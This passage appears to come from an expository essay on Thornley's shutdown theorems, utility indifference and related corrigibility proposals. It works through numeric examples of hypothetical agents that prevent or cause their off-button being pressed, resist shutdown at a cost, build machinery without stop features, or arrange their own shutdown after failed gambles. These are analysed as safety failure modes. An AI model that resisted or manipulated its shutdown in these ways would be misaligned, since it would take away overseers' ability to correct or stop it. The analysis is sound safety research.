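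Developers may have reasons to build risk-weighted agents anyway. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that many people are sensitive to risk and may want AI agents to mirror their preferences. This could make the agents less willing to let humans decide. Neth discusses the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this game, a robot that is unsure what a human wants can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human approve or reject it. Suppose that booking a hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to the human, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because the human would reject the booking whenever its value was negative, so an expected utility maximiser asks.

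A risk-weighted robot may not ask the human. Agents of this kind sometimes avoid free information because they give extra weight to the possibility that it will mislead them. This worry depends on the human's answer being unreliable. If she always approved exactly the bookings that were good for her, asking would never turn out worse than booking or doing nothing, so a risk-weighted robot would ask too.

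### Moving probability between equally good options

Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries is close to *Independence*, the central axiom of expected utility theory (and a different condition from Option Set Independence). Under Independence, an agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of X and a third lottery Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. So if you prefer a holiday to a toaster, you should prefer a coin flip between the holiday and a bicycle to a coin flip between the toaster and the bicycle.

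Thornley's condition requires only that an agent indifferent between X and Y also be indifferent to replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery. An agent that judges lotteries only by their worst possible trajectory satisfies this condition but violates Independence. It might prefer X to Y but be indifferent between the two lotteries that result from mixing each with the same terrible Z.

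In the online discussion of his theorems, Thornley wrote that he had chosen this condition because it was a little weaker than Independence, but had since become convinced that it was not significantly weaker. He said that basically every decision theory that people endorse and that violates Independence also violates his condition.

A theorem that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953 helps to explain why. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they assumed an ordinary ranking of lotteries, a continuity condition, and a very weak form of Independence: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between a 50:50 mixture of X and Z and a 50:50 mixture of Y and Z. They proved that these assumptions are enough for expected utility. Thornley's condition implies this weak form of Independence, so an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences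 that satisfies his condition ranks lotteries by expected utility. The worst-case agent is an exception only because its preferences are not continuous, since it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster like a certainty of disaster.

Taken at face value, this makes the First Theorem less general than it looks. Among agents with complete and continuous preferences, it would cover only those that rank lotteries by expected utility, which excludes, for instance, the risk-averse agents that satisfy betweenness. It would still cover agents with preferential gaps.

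However, the proof needs only the weaker condition that an agent indifferent between two individual trajectories is also indifferent to moving probability from one to the other. The proof uses the full condition to replace the lotteries that follow Prevent or Cause with those that follow Leave. Thornley describes this as moving probability between whole sublotteries, but we can also do it one trajectory at a time, swapping each trajectory for its counterpart with a different radio command.

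Risk-weighted agents accept these swaps because they look only at how likely each level of utility is, and swapping two trajectories with the same utility doesn't change that. But they reject swapping a gamble for a sure thing that they value equally. The cautious robot above is indifferent between U and a sure 3.6, but it values a 50:50 mixture of the two at 2.88, and a mixture that gives the sure 3.6 with probability 0.9 at 3.34.

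The weaker condition extends the theorem to agents that satisfy betweenness but don't maximise expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes two families of such agents. In *weighted expected utility*, each outcome has a weight as well as a utility, so an agent can give bad outcomes more influence. In *disappointment aversion*, outcomes count for more if they are worse than the whole lottery. Both fit the general pattern in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (2024), in which the utility of an outcome can depend on how good the whole lottery is.

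To compare these agents with the cautious robot, give the outcome worth 0 a weight of 2.25 and every other outcome a weight of 1. A weighted-utility agent multiplies each utility by its probability and weight, adds up the results, and divides by the average weight. It values U at 6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2.25) = 4. With the same pressing probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, three kinds of agent would value their options like this:

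| Agent | U | P | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Weighted expected utility | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.14 | 3 |
| Risk-weighted, squaring | 3.6 | 3 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 3 |

The first two agents choose Prevent. The second behaves as the theorem predicts even though it violates Thornley's original condition. It is indifferent between U and a sure 4, but if we mix each 50:50 with a sure 0, it values the mixtures at 1.6 and 1.23.

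Every lottery over three outcomes can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with lines through the points between which the agent is indifferent. For an expected utility maximiser, these lines are straight and parallel. Under betweenness alone, they are still straight but need not be parallel. The First Theorem compares only mixtures of two lotteries, U and P, which all lie on one straight line, so it doesn't matter whether the indifference lines are parallel.

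### Looking ahead and sticking to plans

Thornley defends Backward Induction by arguing that an agent that violated it would not think even one timestep ahead, and that it is hard to see how such an agent could be useful. The agent would have no reason to manipulate its button in a shutdown-influencing state, where the three actions differ only in what happens next. But a delivery robot that didn't think ahead would also have no reason to drive towards an address, because turning the wheel doesn't immediately deliver anything.

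This argument covers agents that don't look ahead at all. An agent could also violate Backward Induction by looking ahead in a different way. Backward Induction requires the agent to predict its own later choices and take them as given. Instead, an agent could compare whole plans, pick the best, and stick to it even if it would later prefer to do something else. (Sticking to plans can also protect agents with incomplete preferences from exploitation, as a later section explains.)

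The two methods can lead to different actions. Suppose that the robot can do its afternoon round by the main road or by a riverside path. This morning it values the main road at 80, the path at 10 and shutting down at 20. It also predicts that its preferences will change by the afternoon and that it will then want to take the path. With pressing probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Method | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Robot chooses |
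|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts it will take the path | 11 | 15 | 19 | Cause |
| Commits to the main road | 74 | 50 | 26 | Prevent |

Neither robot chooses Leave, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. A plan combines one of the three actions with instructions for what to do if the button stays unpressed, and the robot could combine the same instructions with any of the actions. If it prefers following those instructions to shutting down, then by Better Chances it prefers the plan that begins with Prevent to the one that begins with Leave. If it prefers shutting down, it prefers the plan that begins with Cause. So a plan that begins with Leave can be best only if the robot has no preference between shutting down and following the plan's instructions.

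The agent doesn't need to be certain about its later choices either. Neth argues that advanced agents probably won't be certain how they will update their beliefs, partly because ideal updating is computationally intractable and partly because they are physical systems that can go wrong. A robot that is unsure whether it will take the road or the path can include that uncertainty in its unpressed lottery. The proof still works as long as the robot is equally unsure after each of the three actions.

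A risk-weighted agent's choices can depend on how it combines risks over time. The cautious robot treated Prevent as one large lottery, as Backward Induction requires. Suppose it instead valued U first, at 3.6, and then treated U as a sure 3.6. Prevent would give it a 0.4 chance of 3.6 and otherwise 3, which it would value at 3 + 0.4² × 0.6 = 3.096. Leave would be worth 3.006 and Cause 3. The robot would now choose Prevent, even though its attitude to risk has not changed.

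We could therefore weaken all three conditions and still prove that an agent with a preference about its button will reliably act on it. The agent only has to predict its later choices or commit to them, and to accept swaps between single trajectories. We can also drop the second half of Better Chances, though we would then lose the result that an agent with no preference between U and P has no preference among its actions. But the proof still needs betweenness for mixtures of U and P, because without it a cautious agent can cause a press it would rather avoid.

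## The Second Theorem: discriminating agents rarely lack a preference about shutdown

An agent that satisfies the First Theorem's conditions has no reason to manipulate its button if it has no preference between its unpressed and pressed lotteries. The Second Theorem limits how often a useful agent can lack such a preference. If an agent's preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and it cares about how well it does its job, it will have a preference between the two trajectories in most pairs of a shorter and a longer trajectory.

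### The theorem and its proof

**Second Theorem.** Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y. Then:

1. Any lottery that the agent prefers to X, it also prefers to Y.
2. Any lottery that the agent disprefers to X, it also disprefers to Y.
3. Any lottery that the agent prefers to Y, it also prefers to X.
4. Any lottery that the agent disprefers to Y, it also disprefers to X.

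Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them (X ∼ Y). If the agent prefers some lottery Z to X, then Z ≻ Y by Transitivity, as shown in the proof of the First Theorem. This proves the first clause. If instead X ≻ Z, then Transitivity gives Y ≻ Z, which proves the second. Swapping X and Y proves the other two.

Option Set Independence lets us combine preferences from different choices. Without it, an agent could be indifferent between X and Y in one choice and prefer Z to X in another, and we couldn't infer anything about its preference between Z and Y.

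The theorem fails without Completeness. If the first clause applied to the ice cream customer, they would have to prefer mint choc chip to pistachio, but they don't.

### The fact-finding agent

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent trained to discover facts. To be useful, it must mostly prefer discovering more facts to discovering fewer, at least between trajectories of the same length. Otherwise we couldn't rely on it to choose the trajectory with more facts.

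Suppose there are six short trajectories, in which the agent discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 facts respectively, and six long trajectories with the same numbers of facts. Within each set, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. We assume nothing about how it compares short trajectories with long ones.

There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 2. It prefers the long trajectory with 3 facts to the long one with 2, so by the theorem it also prefers the long one with 3 to the short one. It likewise prefers the long trajectories with 4 and 5 facts to the short one, and it prefers the short one to the long ones with 0 and 1. So the agent can lack a preference between a given short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, and vice versa. It therefore lacks a preference in at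 most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30.

An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this maximum, because it is indifferent between short and long trajectories with the same number of facts. An agent that treats a long trajectory as worth one extra fact has only five ties. An agent that prefers every long trajectory to every short one has none.

With m short trajectories and n long ones, each set strictly ranked, the number of ties is at most the smaller of m and n. There are m × n short-long pairs, so the share of ties is at most 1 divided by the larger of m and n. For 100 short and 100 long trajectories, that is 100 pairs out of 10,000, or 1%. Adding more lengths with 100 trajectories each doesn't raise this limit, because it applies to every pair of lengths.

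### The knife edge

In his 2025 paper on POST-agency, Thornley describes this result as a knife edge. The agent must rank the short and long trajectories exactly equally for us to be sure that it will neither resist nor seek shutdown.

Suppose a delivery robot expects to make ten deliveries if it keeps running and two if someone presses its button now. Its designers make it value shutting down as much as eight extra deliveries, so it is indifferent between running and shutting down. Then someone loads an eleventh parcel, and the robot prefers to keep running. If a road closure had instead cut the expected number to nine, it would have preferred to shut down. Thornley applies the same description to the 2015 theorems of Soares and colleagues.

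An agent could lack a preference between more pairs of trajectories if it violated Transitivity. Suppose the fact-finding agent ignored differences of a single fact when comparing short trajectories with long ones, just as the coffee drinker ignores half a gram of sugar. It would then lack a preference in 16 of the 36 pairs. But it would still have a preference when the difference was two or more facts, so this would protect the button only when little was at stake.

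### From preferences to manipulation

Suppose the fact-finding agent is in a shutdown-influencing state. If someone presses the button, it gets a short trajectory with 3 facts. Otherwise, it expects a long trajectory with 5. An agent that cares only about facts is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 3, so by the Second Theorem it prefers the long one with 5 to the short one with 3. By the First Theorem, it therefore reliably tries to prevent the press. If the probability of a press is 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Cause, the expected number of facts is 4.8, 4 and 3.2 respectively.

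This argument needs the six conditions from the First Theorem plus Completeness. Thornley concludes only that discriminating agents will *often* try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, because doing so will often shift probability from one trajectory to another that they prefer.

### What the count leaves out

The agent has a preference in 30 of the 36 pairs, but some pairs may come up every day and others never, so it won't necessarily have a preference about its button 83% of the time. For example, if the agent never loses a fact it has found, running for longer gives it at least as many facts as stopping now, so only 21 of the 36 pairs can come up. If it cares only about facts, it is indifferent in 6 of those pairs and prefers to keep running in the other 15.

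The ties occur when there is nothing left to find. Similarly, a robot that cares only about deliveries might be indifferent to shutdown every evening, when its van is empty, but never in the morning. Even in the evening, it would be indifferent only if it were certain that no more work was coming. If it thought there was a 1% chance of one more parcel, and that waiting could do no harm, by Better Chances it would prefer to stay on.

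The theorem also doesn't determine which way the agent's preferences run. The agent could prefer every short trajectory to every long one, or the reverse, depending on its goals and on what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad argues that Thornley's results therefore support worries about catastrophe only if we add assumptions about agents' beliefs and their respect for human preferences. The direction matters more to Thorstad than to Thornley, who counts a preference either way as a problem, because Thorstad drops the ban on causing a button press and so objects only to a preference for staying on.

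Thornley calls his own example "unduly precise" because a fact-finding agent could be useful with a rougher ranking of its trajectories. Suppose the agent sorts the six short trajectories into three levels: poor (0 or 1 fact), fair (2 or 3) and good (4 or 5). It sorts the long trajectories the same way and is indifferent within each level. Each short level can then tie with one long level, which allows 12 ties instead of 6. With two levels of three trajectories each, the maximum is 18.

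Uneven levels allow indifference in even more pairs. An agent that cares only about whether it finds at least one fact could be indifferent in 26 of the 36 pairs. It might still be useful if we wanted only one fact.

But an agent with a coarse ranking of trajectories can still have a fine-grained ranking of *lotteries*. Even if the agent cares only about success or failure, Better Chances implies that it prefers a 0.95 chance of success to a 0.94 chance. So if it is uncertain about what it will achieve, then in a shutdown-influencing state it would be indifferent about the button only if a press left its chance of success exactly the same.

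### Is the theorem too elementary?

One reader of Thornley's online post complained that the Second Theorem was well known, easy to prove, and harder to follow than it needed to be. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, we can treat each group of options it is indifferent between as a single option. The theorem then follows immediately, because anything better than one member of a group is better than every other member. The reader thought the same shortcut would also clarify the proof of the First Theorem.

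Thornley replied that the detail helps guide the search for solutions. Working on the Second and Third Theorems first made him think that incomplete preferences might help with the shutdown problem. The reader answered that in that case the theorem had served its purpose.

The reader is right about the mathematics. Thornley takes the two transitivity rules in his proof from a lemma by Amartya Sen. But the shortcut works only for agents with complete preferences. We can't put the ice cream customer's three flavours in one group, because the customer prefers one mint to the other. A proof that begins by grouping the options makes it easy to overlook Completeness, the condition Thornley later proposed to drop.

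### Utility indifference

An older proposal keeps Completeness and tries to make the agent indifferent to its button in every situation. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. An AI that wanted to avoid this would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's utility function so that it didn't care whether the explosives went off, without changing its other goals.

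One could instead make the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, but Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. He therefore changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

The change consists of a correcting term, which the agent receives in addition to its shutdown utility if someone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the term depends on the agent's first action, the one it takes before any press:

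correcting term = expected task utility if the button stays unpressed − expected shutdown utility if someone presses it

If someone presses the button, the agent expects its shutdown utility plus this term, which together equal the task utility it would have expected without a press.

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which the default action was worth 10 if the button stayed unpressed, manipulation in either direction lowered this to 9, and the shutdown payoff was 5. Without a correcting term, the agent tried to prevent the press. With one:

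| First action | Value if unpressed | Correcting term | Value if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Try to prevent | 9 | 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Try to cause | 9 | 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

The agent now chooses the default, whatever the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any task utility to change that probability. Until it observes a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the task utility and believes that nobody will press the button. But when manipulation doesn't reduce task utility, as in a shutdown-influencing state, the agent is indifferent among Prevent, Leave and Cause, so it has no reason to choose Leave.

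### Does utility indifference violate Option Set Independence?

This agent may seem to contradict the Second Theorem, because it can rank its tasks as finely as we like and still be indifferent about the button in every situation. Thornley's explanation is that it violates Option Set Independence. When a reader of his online post asked how, he gave an example with three options:

- **A:** avoid shutdown and get utility 1.
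- **B:** shut down now.
- **C:** avoid shutdown and get utility 2.

Adding C changes the agent's preference between A and B. If only A and B are available, the correcting term makes B worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. If C is also available, the term makes B worth 2, so the agent is indifferent between B and C and prefers B to A.

The reader was not convinced, and mainly questioned whether the correcting term depends on the agent's later options. If the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser with one odd belief, it ranks its actions by fixed numbers that don't depend on what else is available.

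The reader's description of the agent is legitimate. The online post *Utility vs Probability* explains that we can reproduce the effect of a changed belief by changing an agent's utilities. For example, suppose an agent can't affect whether some event happens. If we double its utilities in the worlds where the event happens, it makes the same choices as if we had doubled the odds of the event. So an agent with accurate beliefs and a corrected utility function can behave like an agent with an ordinary utility function and an odd belief.

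Whether the condition fails depends on when A and C are available. If A, B and C are all first actions, the reader is right about the formula that Soares and colleagues use. The value of each first action depends on what would follow *that* action if the button stayed unpressed, so adding C doesn't change the value of B. (If B makes a press certain, the formula also has no clear answer, because it asks what the agent would expect after an event with zero probability. Armstrong had already warned about this kind of division of zero by zero.)

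Thornley's pattern does appear if A and C are things the agent could do *later*. Suppose a robot's only possible job this afternoon is a short round worth 1. The correcting term makes shutting down at noon worth 1 as well. If the supervisor then also offers it a long round worth 2, the term raises the value of shutting down at noon to 2. The robot now prefers shutting down to the short round, though neither option itself has changed.

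Other statements of the method make this dependence explicit. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) calculates the compensation from the best policy the agent could follow later. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, defines it using the maximum expected utility the agent could obtain.

Thornley's reading therefore holds for the comparison that matters to the Second Theorem, between shutting down and carrying on. The robot is indifferent between shutdown and the short round in one situation, and between shutdown and the long round in the other, but it prefers the long round to the short one. The theorem implies that no single complete and transitive ranking could contain all three attitudes.

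We could defend the reader's position by treating shutdown as a different outcome when only the short round is ahead than when the long round is ahead. Armstrong's original proposal does something similar. It assigns utilities to whole possible worlds, and corrects the utility of each world in which the event happens by comparing that world with others that share its history up to that point. The agent can then have one fixed ranking and satisfy Option Set Independence. This doesn't contradict the Second Theorem, because the theorem allows some ties and the correction puts them where the agent needs them.

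### Problems with utility indifference

However we classify it, utility indifference doesn't solve the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues found two main faults in their version of it.

The first concerns machines that the agent builds or controls. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would lower the agent's task utility from 10 to 9.9. Leaving this feature out would make a press disastrous, with a shutdown utility of −1,000 instead of 0. But the correcting term would then be 1,010, so the agent would still value a press at 10 and would leave the feature out. It would risk any disaster after a press to avoid even a tiny loss in task utility, because it expects the correcting term to offset the disaster fully.

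The second fault is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent will get utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected task utility *given no press* would be 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. More generally, it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that humans would press the button.

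Soares and colleagues thought that changing how the agent reasons about its actions might fix the second fault, but that the first would be harder to fix because the compensation is central to the method. Armstrong replied that a small tweak might resolve the problems they raised. He also acknowledged that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its button and might dismantle it for raw materials, so the method would need other measures alongside it.

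*Human Control* gives conditions under which utility indifference does work. Among other things, the agent must remain able to obey a shutdown instruction whatever it did earlier, and its indifference must be enough to keep the human properly informed and alert. The machinery example violates the first condition. Jessica Taylor's variant, causal indifference, avoids that problem. The agent gives fixed weights to the cases in which it does and doesn't receive a shutdown instruction, and ignores its own influence on which occurs. It therefore has a reason to prepare for shutdown but no reason to make it more or less likely.

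Another reader of Thornley's post suggested dividing the agent's utility by the probability that it stays on, so that a larger payoff for surviving would offset a higher chance of shutdown. Thornley found the idea promising but similar to Armstrong's, and worried that we don't yet know how to specify an agent's utility function precisely enough to add such a correction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) develops a newer form of compensation. The agent can refuse any shutdown request or change to its goals without penalty. For each action, it receives the reward it would have expected if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down on the way, while a detour to disable the shutdown signal makes the trip worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting any request is worth 10.1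 and the detour is worth at most 9.1, so the agent takes the direct route and shuts down if asked.

Hudson says the method meets four of the five requirements set out by Soares and colleagues, and that an extension covers the fifth, which concerns agents that the agent builds. But the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking a request when doing so has no downside for the agent. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that interfering with the shutdown channel always has at least a small downside for the agent.

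## The Third Theorem: patient agents will pay to influence shutdown

In a shutdown-influencing state, an agent can manipulate its button without giving anything up, but most real manipulation would take time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley uses the Third Theorem to argue that we can't rely on this to make agents leave their buttons alone, because an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept less now to influence whether it shuts down later.

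### Why the First Theorem does not cover costs

Suppose locking the door takes the delivery robot ten minutes, so that it delivers nine parcels instead of ten if the button stays unpressed. Its unpressed lottery is then worse after Prevent than after Leave, and the proof of the First Theorem fails at its first step, which requires the agent to be indifferent between those two lotteries. The robot could prefer running to shutting down and still leave the door unlocked, because it values the tenth parcel more than a slightly lower chance of a press.

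Thornley calls considerations like this *resource-preserving reasons* to leave the button alone. He distinguishes them from *terminal reasons*, which an agent has if it dislikes manipulating the button for its own sake. The next section discusses terminal reasons.

### Utilities at each timestep

The Third Theorem assumes that a real number, called a utility, can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. For the fact-finding agent, this could be the number of facts it discovers in that timestep.

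Under **Pareto Indifference**, the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they give it the same utility at every timestep and someone presses the button at the same timestep in both. If utility is the number of deliveries, for example, the robot can care which road it took only if the road affects deliveries.

This condition lets us write a trajectory as a list of utilities, with "shutdown" at the timestep when someone presses the button. In (6, 2, shutdown), the agent gets utility 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. In the examples below, (10, 5) is short for (10, 5, shutdown). In (10, shutdown), someone presses the button one timestep earlier.

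### What counts as patience

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it gets its utility, so it is indifferent between (1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown) and (0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown), which contain the same utilities in a different order. The theorem holds under a much weaker assumption.

**Minimal Patience.** In at least one case, the agent prefers Invest to Baseline and Baseline to Borrow, where the three trajectories have these forms:

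| Name | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | (**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**) | (9, 7) |
| Baseline | (**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**) | (10, 5) |
| Borrow | (**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**) | (11, 3) |

The bold letters stand for sequences of utilities, which may be empty. The number e is positive, and k and l can be any numbers. In Invest, the agent gives up e units at the earlier timestep to gain ke units at the later one. In Borrow, it takes e extra units earlier and loses le units later. For example, an agent satisfies the condition if it prefers (9, 7) to (10, 5) and prefers (10, 5) to (11, 3).

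An agent could violate Minimal Patience by using later utility only to break ties. It would prefer (10, 5) to (10, 3), but it would prefer (10, 0) to (9, 1,000). Thornley expects such agents to be of little use, because each action begins a new timestep. An agent that acted several times a second and cared only about the next timestep would seem to us as if it were "flailing wildly".

Minimal Patience requires only that the agent would make these trades in one case, but a useful agent would have to make them in many. Thornley therefore also defines **Patience**, which consists of the same two preferences but does not specify the values, so that we can ask which values make it true of a given agent.

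### The theorem and its proof

The theorem adds a fourth trajectory, Stop, which matches Baseline until someone presses the button at the later timestep. We can write it as (**a**, i, **b**, shutdown), which is (10, shutdown) in the example.

**Third Theorem.** Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Then for all values that make Patience true of it, at least one of these holds:

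1. The agent prefers Invest to Stop.
2. The agent prefers Stop to Borrow.

In the first case, the agent accepts e units less at an earlier timestep in a trajectory where it avoids a later shutdown. In the second, it accepts e units less in a trajectory where the shutdown happens.

The proof depends on how the agent compares Baseline with Stop. Patience implies that Invest ≻ Baseline ≻ Borrow. Completeness implies that the agent prefers Baseline to Stop, prefers Stop to Baseline, or is indifferent between them.

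If the agent prefers continuing, then Baseline ≻ Stop. Since Invest ≻ Baseline, Transitivity gives Invest ≻ Stop, which is the first clause. In the example, the agent prefers (9, 7) to (10, shutdown).

**The agent prefers shutdown.** If Stop ≻ Baseline, then Stop ≻ Borrow by Transitivity, because Baseline ≻ Borrow. This is the second clause. The agent prefers (10, shutdown) to (11, 3).

**The agent is indifferent.** If Baseline ∼ Stop, then Invest ≻ Baseline ∼ Stop, so Invest ≻ Stop. Also, Stop ∼ Baseline ≻ Borrow, so Stop ≻ Borrow. Both clauses hold.

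As in the other proofs, Option Set Independence lets us combine preferences from different choices.

Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more. Here k is the number of later units an agent wants for each unit it gives up now, so a more patient agent has a smaller k. If 10 extra units are available later, an agent with k = 2 would give up 5 units now, and an agent with k = 1.25 would give up 8.

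### A preferential gap would block the proof

The proof uses Completeness to rule out a fourth possibility, that the agent has a preferential gap between Baseline and Stop. Such an agent might still prefer (9, 7) to (10, 5), but we could not use Transitivity to infer how it compares (9, 7) with (10, shutdown), because it would neither have a preference between (10, 5) and (10, shutdown) nor be indifferent between them.

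The theorem is false without Completeness. For example, an agent might add up its utilities when it compares trajectories of the same length, but have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. This agent is perfectly patient and satisfies all the other conditions, but it has no preference between Stop and Invest, or between Stop and Borrow.

A small gap might not be enough. The ice cream customer would take the pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. Similarly, an agent with a gap between (10, 5) and (10, shutdown) might still prefer (9, 7) to (10, shutdown) if 7 is a large enough improvement on 5.

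### Giving up 50 facts to find 101

Thornley illustrates the theorem with the fact-finding agent. He assumes it would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, whatever happens afterwards. This requires little patience, since the agent only has to be willing to wait one timestep to discover slightly more than twice as many facts.

He also makes a side assumption that another timestep in which the agent finds nothing is worth the same to it as shutting down at once. The agent is therefore indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown). Putting the two assumptions together gives:

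(0, 101, shutdown) ≻ (50, 0, shutdown) ∼ (50, shutdown)

By Transitivity, the agent prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It would give up all 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutting down at the second. Thornley infers that, to prevent shutdown, it would be willing to spend all the resources it could have used to find those facts.

The side assumption determines whether the agent gives up facts to stay on or to shut down. Suppose instead that the agent is perfectly patient and values shutting down one timestep earlier as much as 60 facts. Then it values (50, shutdown) at 110, (0, 101, shutdown) at 101, and (100, 0, shutdown) at 100, so it would give up 50 facts to shut down but not to stay on.

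### How much a discounting agent would give up

In reinforcement learning, designers usually represent patience with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with discount factor d values utility n timesteps away dⁿ times as much as the same utility now. Thornley's fact-finding agent needs a discount factor of only about 0.5 to prefer 101 facts at the next timestep to 50 now.

Suppose that an agent will get 100 units of utility ten timesteps from now if it is still running. It is certain that someone will press its button before then unless it pays to prevent this now, and certain that paying would work. Nothing else is at stake, and shutdown is worth zero. The agent would give up at most 100 × d¹⁰ units:

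| Discount factor | Most it would give up now | Later units it wants per unit given up (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | more than 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 35 | more than 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 90 | more than 1.1 |

These numbers depend on the length of a timestep. An agent that acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 is very impatient, since it values utility a minute away at only about 0.2% of the same utility now. An agent that acts once a day with the same factor would give up 90 units of utility now for 100 ten days later.

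With this kind of discounting, the agent doesn't change its mind about a trade merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that some commonly used alternatives lack this property. For example, suppose an agent divides utility n timesteps away by n + 1. It plans to pay 60 units at timestep 9 to avoid losing 100 units to a shutdown at timestep 10. At timestep 0, the payment counts as 6 and the gain as about 9, so the plan looks worthwhile. At timestep 9, the payment counts as 60 and the gain as only 50, so the agent no longer wants to pay. A designer therefore couldn't infer what such an agent would do about its button from its current plans alone.

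### What the theorem does not prove

The Third Theorem's conclusion ranks whole trajectories and doesn't include the probability that the button is pressed. An agent that prefers (9, 7) to (10, shutdown) would choose the first if it could have either for certain. Real manipulation would more often be a gamble, such as giving up 1 unit to lower the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.4. The theorem's conditions don't cover how the agent handles risk, so they don't determine whether it would take that gamble. Thornley writes only that the theorem "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation.

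The theorem also pairs survival with a gain in later utility. Suppose an agent is indifferent between (10, 5) and (10, shutdown), and always prefers more utility to less at the same timestep. It would not give up 1 unit at the first timestep to survive and get 5 at the second, because (9, 5) is worse than (10, 5) and therefore worse than (10, shutdown). By the theorem, it would prefer (9, 7) to (10, shutdown), but only because survival comes with 7 units instead of 5.

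Something similar can happen when the agent prefers to continue. If it only slightly prefers (10, 5) to (10, shutdown), it may be unwilling to give up 1 unit to survive with 5, although it would give up 1 unit to survive with 7. We could show that it would give up *some* amount to survive with 5 if we also assumed continuity, meaning that a small enough loss of utility never reverses a strict preference. The agent would then prefer, say, (9.99, 5) to (10, shutdown).

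One reader of Thornley's online post thought that the theorem added nothing to a simple informal argument: if an agent is ever willing to give up something early for a later gain, then by Completeness it sees staying on as either a gain or a loss, and so it will give up something to influence whether it is shut down. This is roughly right, but it leaves out agents that are indifferent to staying on and agents whose preference is too weak to justify the smallest sacrifice available. The theorem shows that both would make a sacrifice in some other situation, where staying on leads to a better or worse outcome than it does in this one.

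Thornley's 50-fact example avoids this problem because the side assumption fixes the value of shutdown. The agent compares finding 50 facts and then shutting down with finding none at first but staying on and finding 101 later, so it really would be giving up the 50 facts to stay on. But the example still assumes that giving them up is certain to prevent shutdown.

### The break-even cost

To bring in probabilities, we can go back to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose that trying to prevent a press costs it c units, whether or not someone presses the button anyway. Let U and P now stand for the values of the unpressed and pressed lotteries before subtracting this cost. Then:

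- **Leave** is worth g × P + (1 − g) × U
- **Prevent** is worth f × P + (1 − f) × U − c

Prevent is worth more whenever:

(g − f) × (U − P) > c

The agent tries to prevent a press if the resulting drop in the probability of a press, multiplied by what the agent would lose from one, is greater than the cost. In the First Theorem's example, the break-even cost is (0.5 − 0.1) × (100 − 20) = 32 units, so the robot would lock the door at a cost of 31 but not 33. Similarly, an agent will try to cause a press at a cost of c if (h − g) × (P − U) is greater than c.

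In his later paper on POST-agency, Thornley gives a case of this kind, in which an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| Action | Paperclips at first timestep | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips at second timestep, if still running | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting costs 1 paperclip, but the break-even cost is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists.

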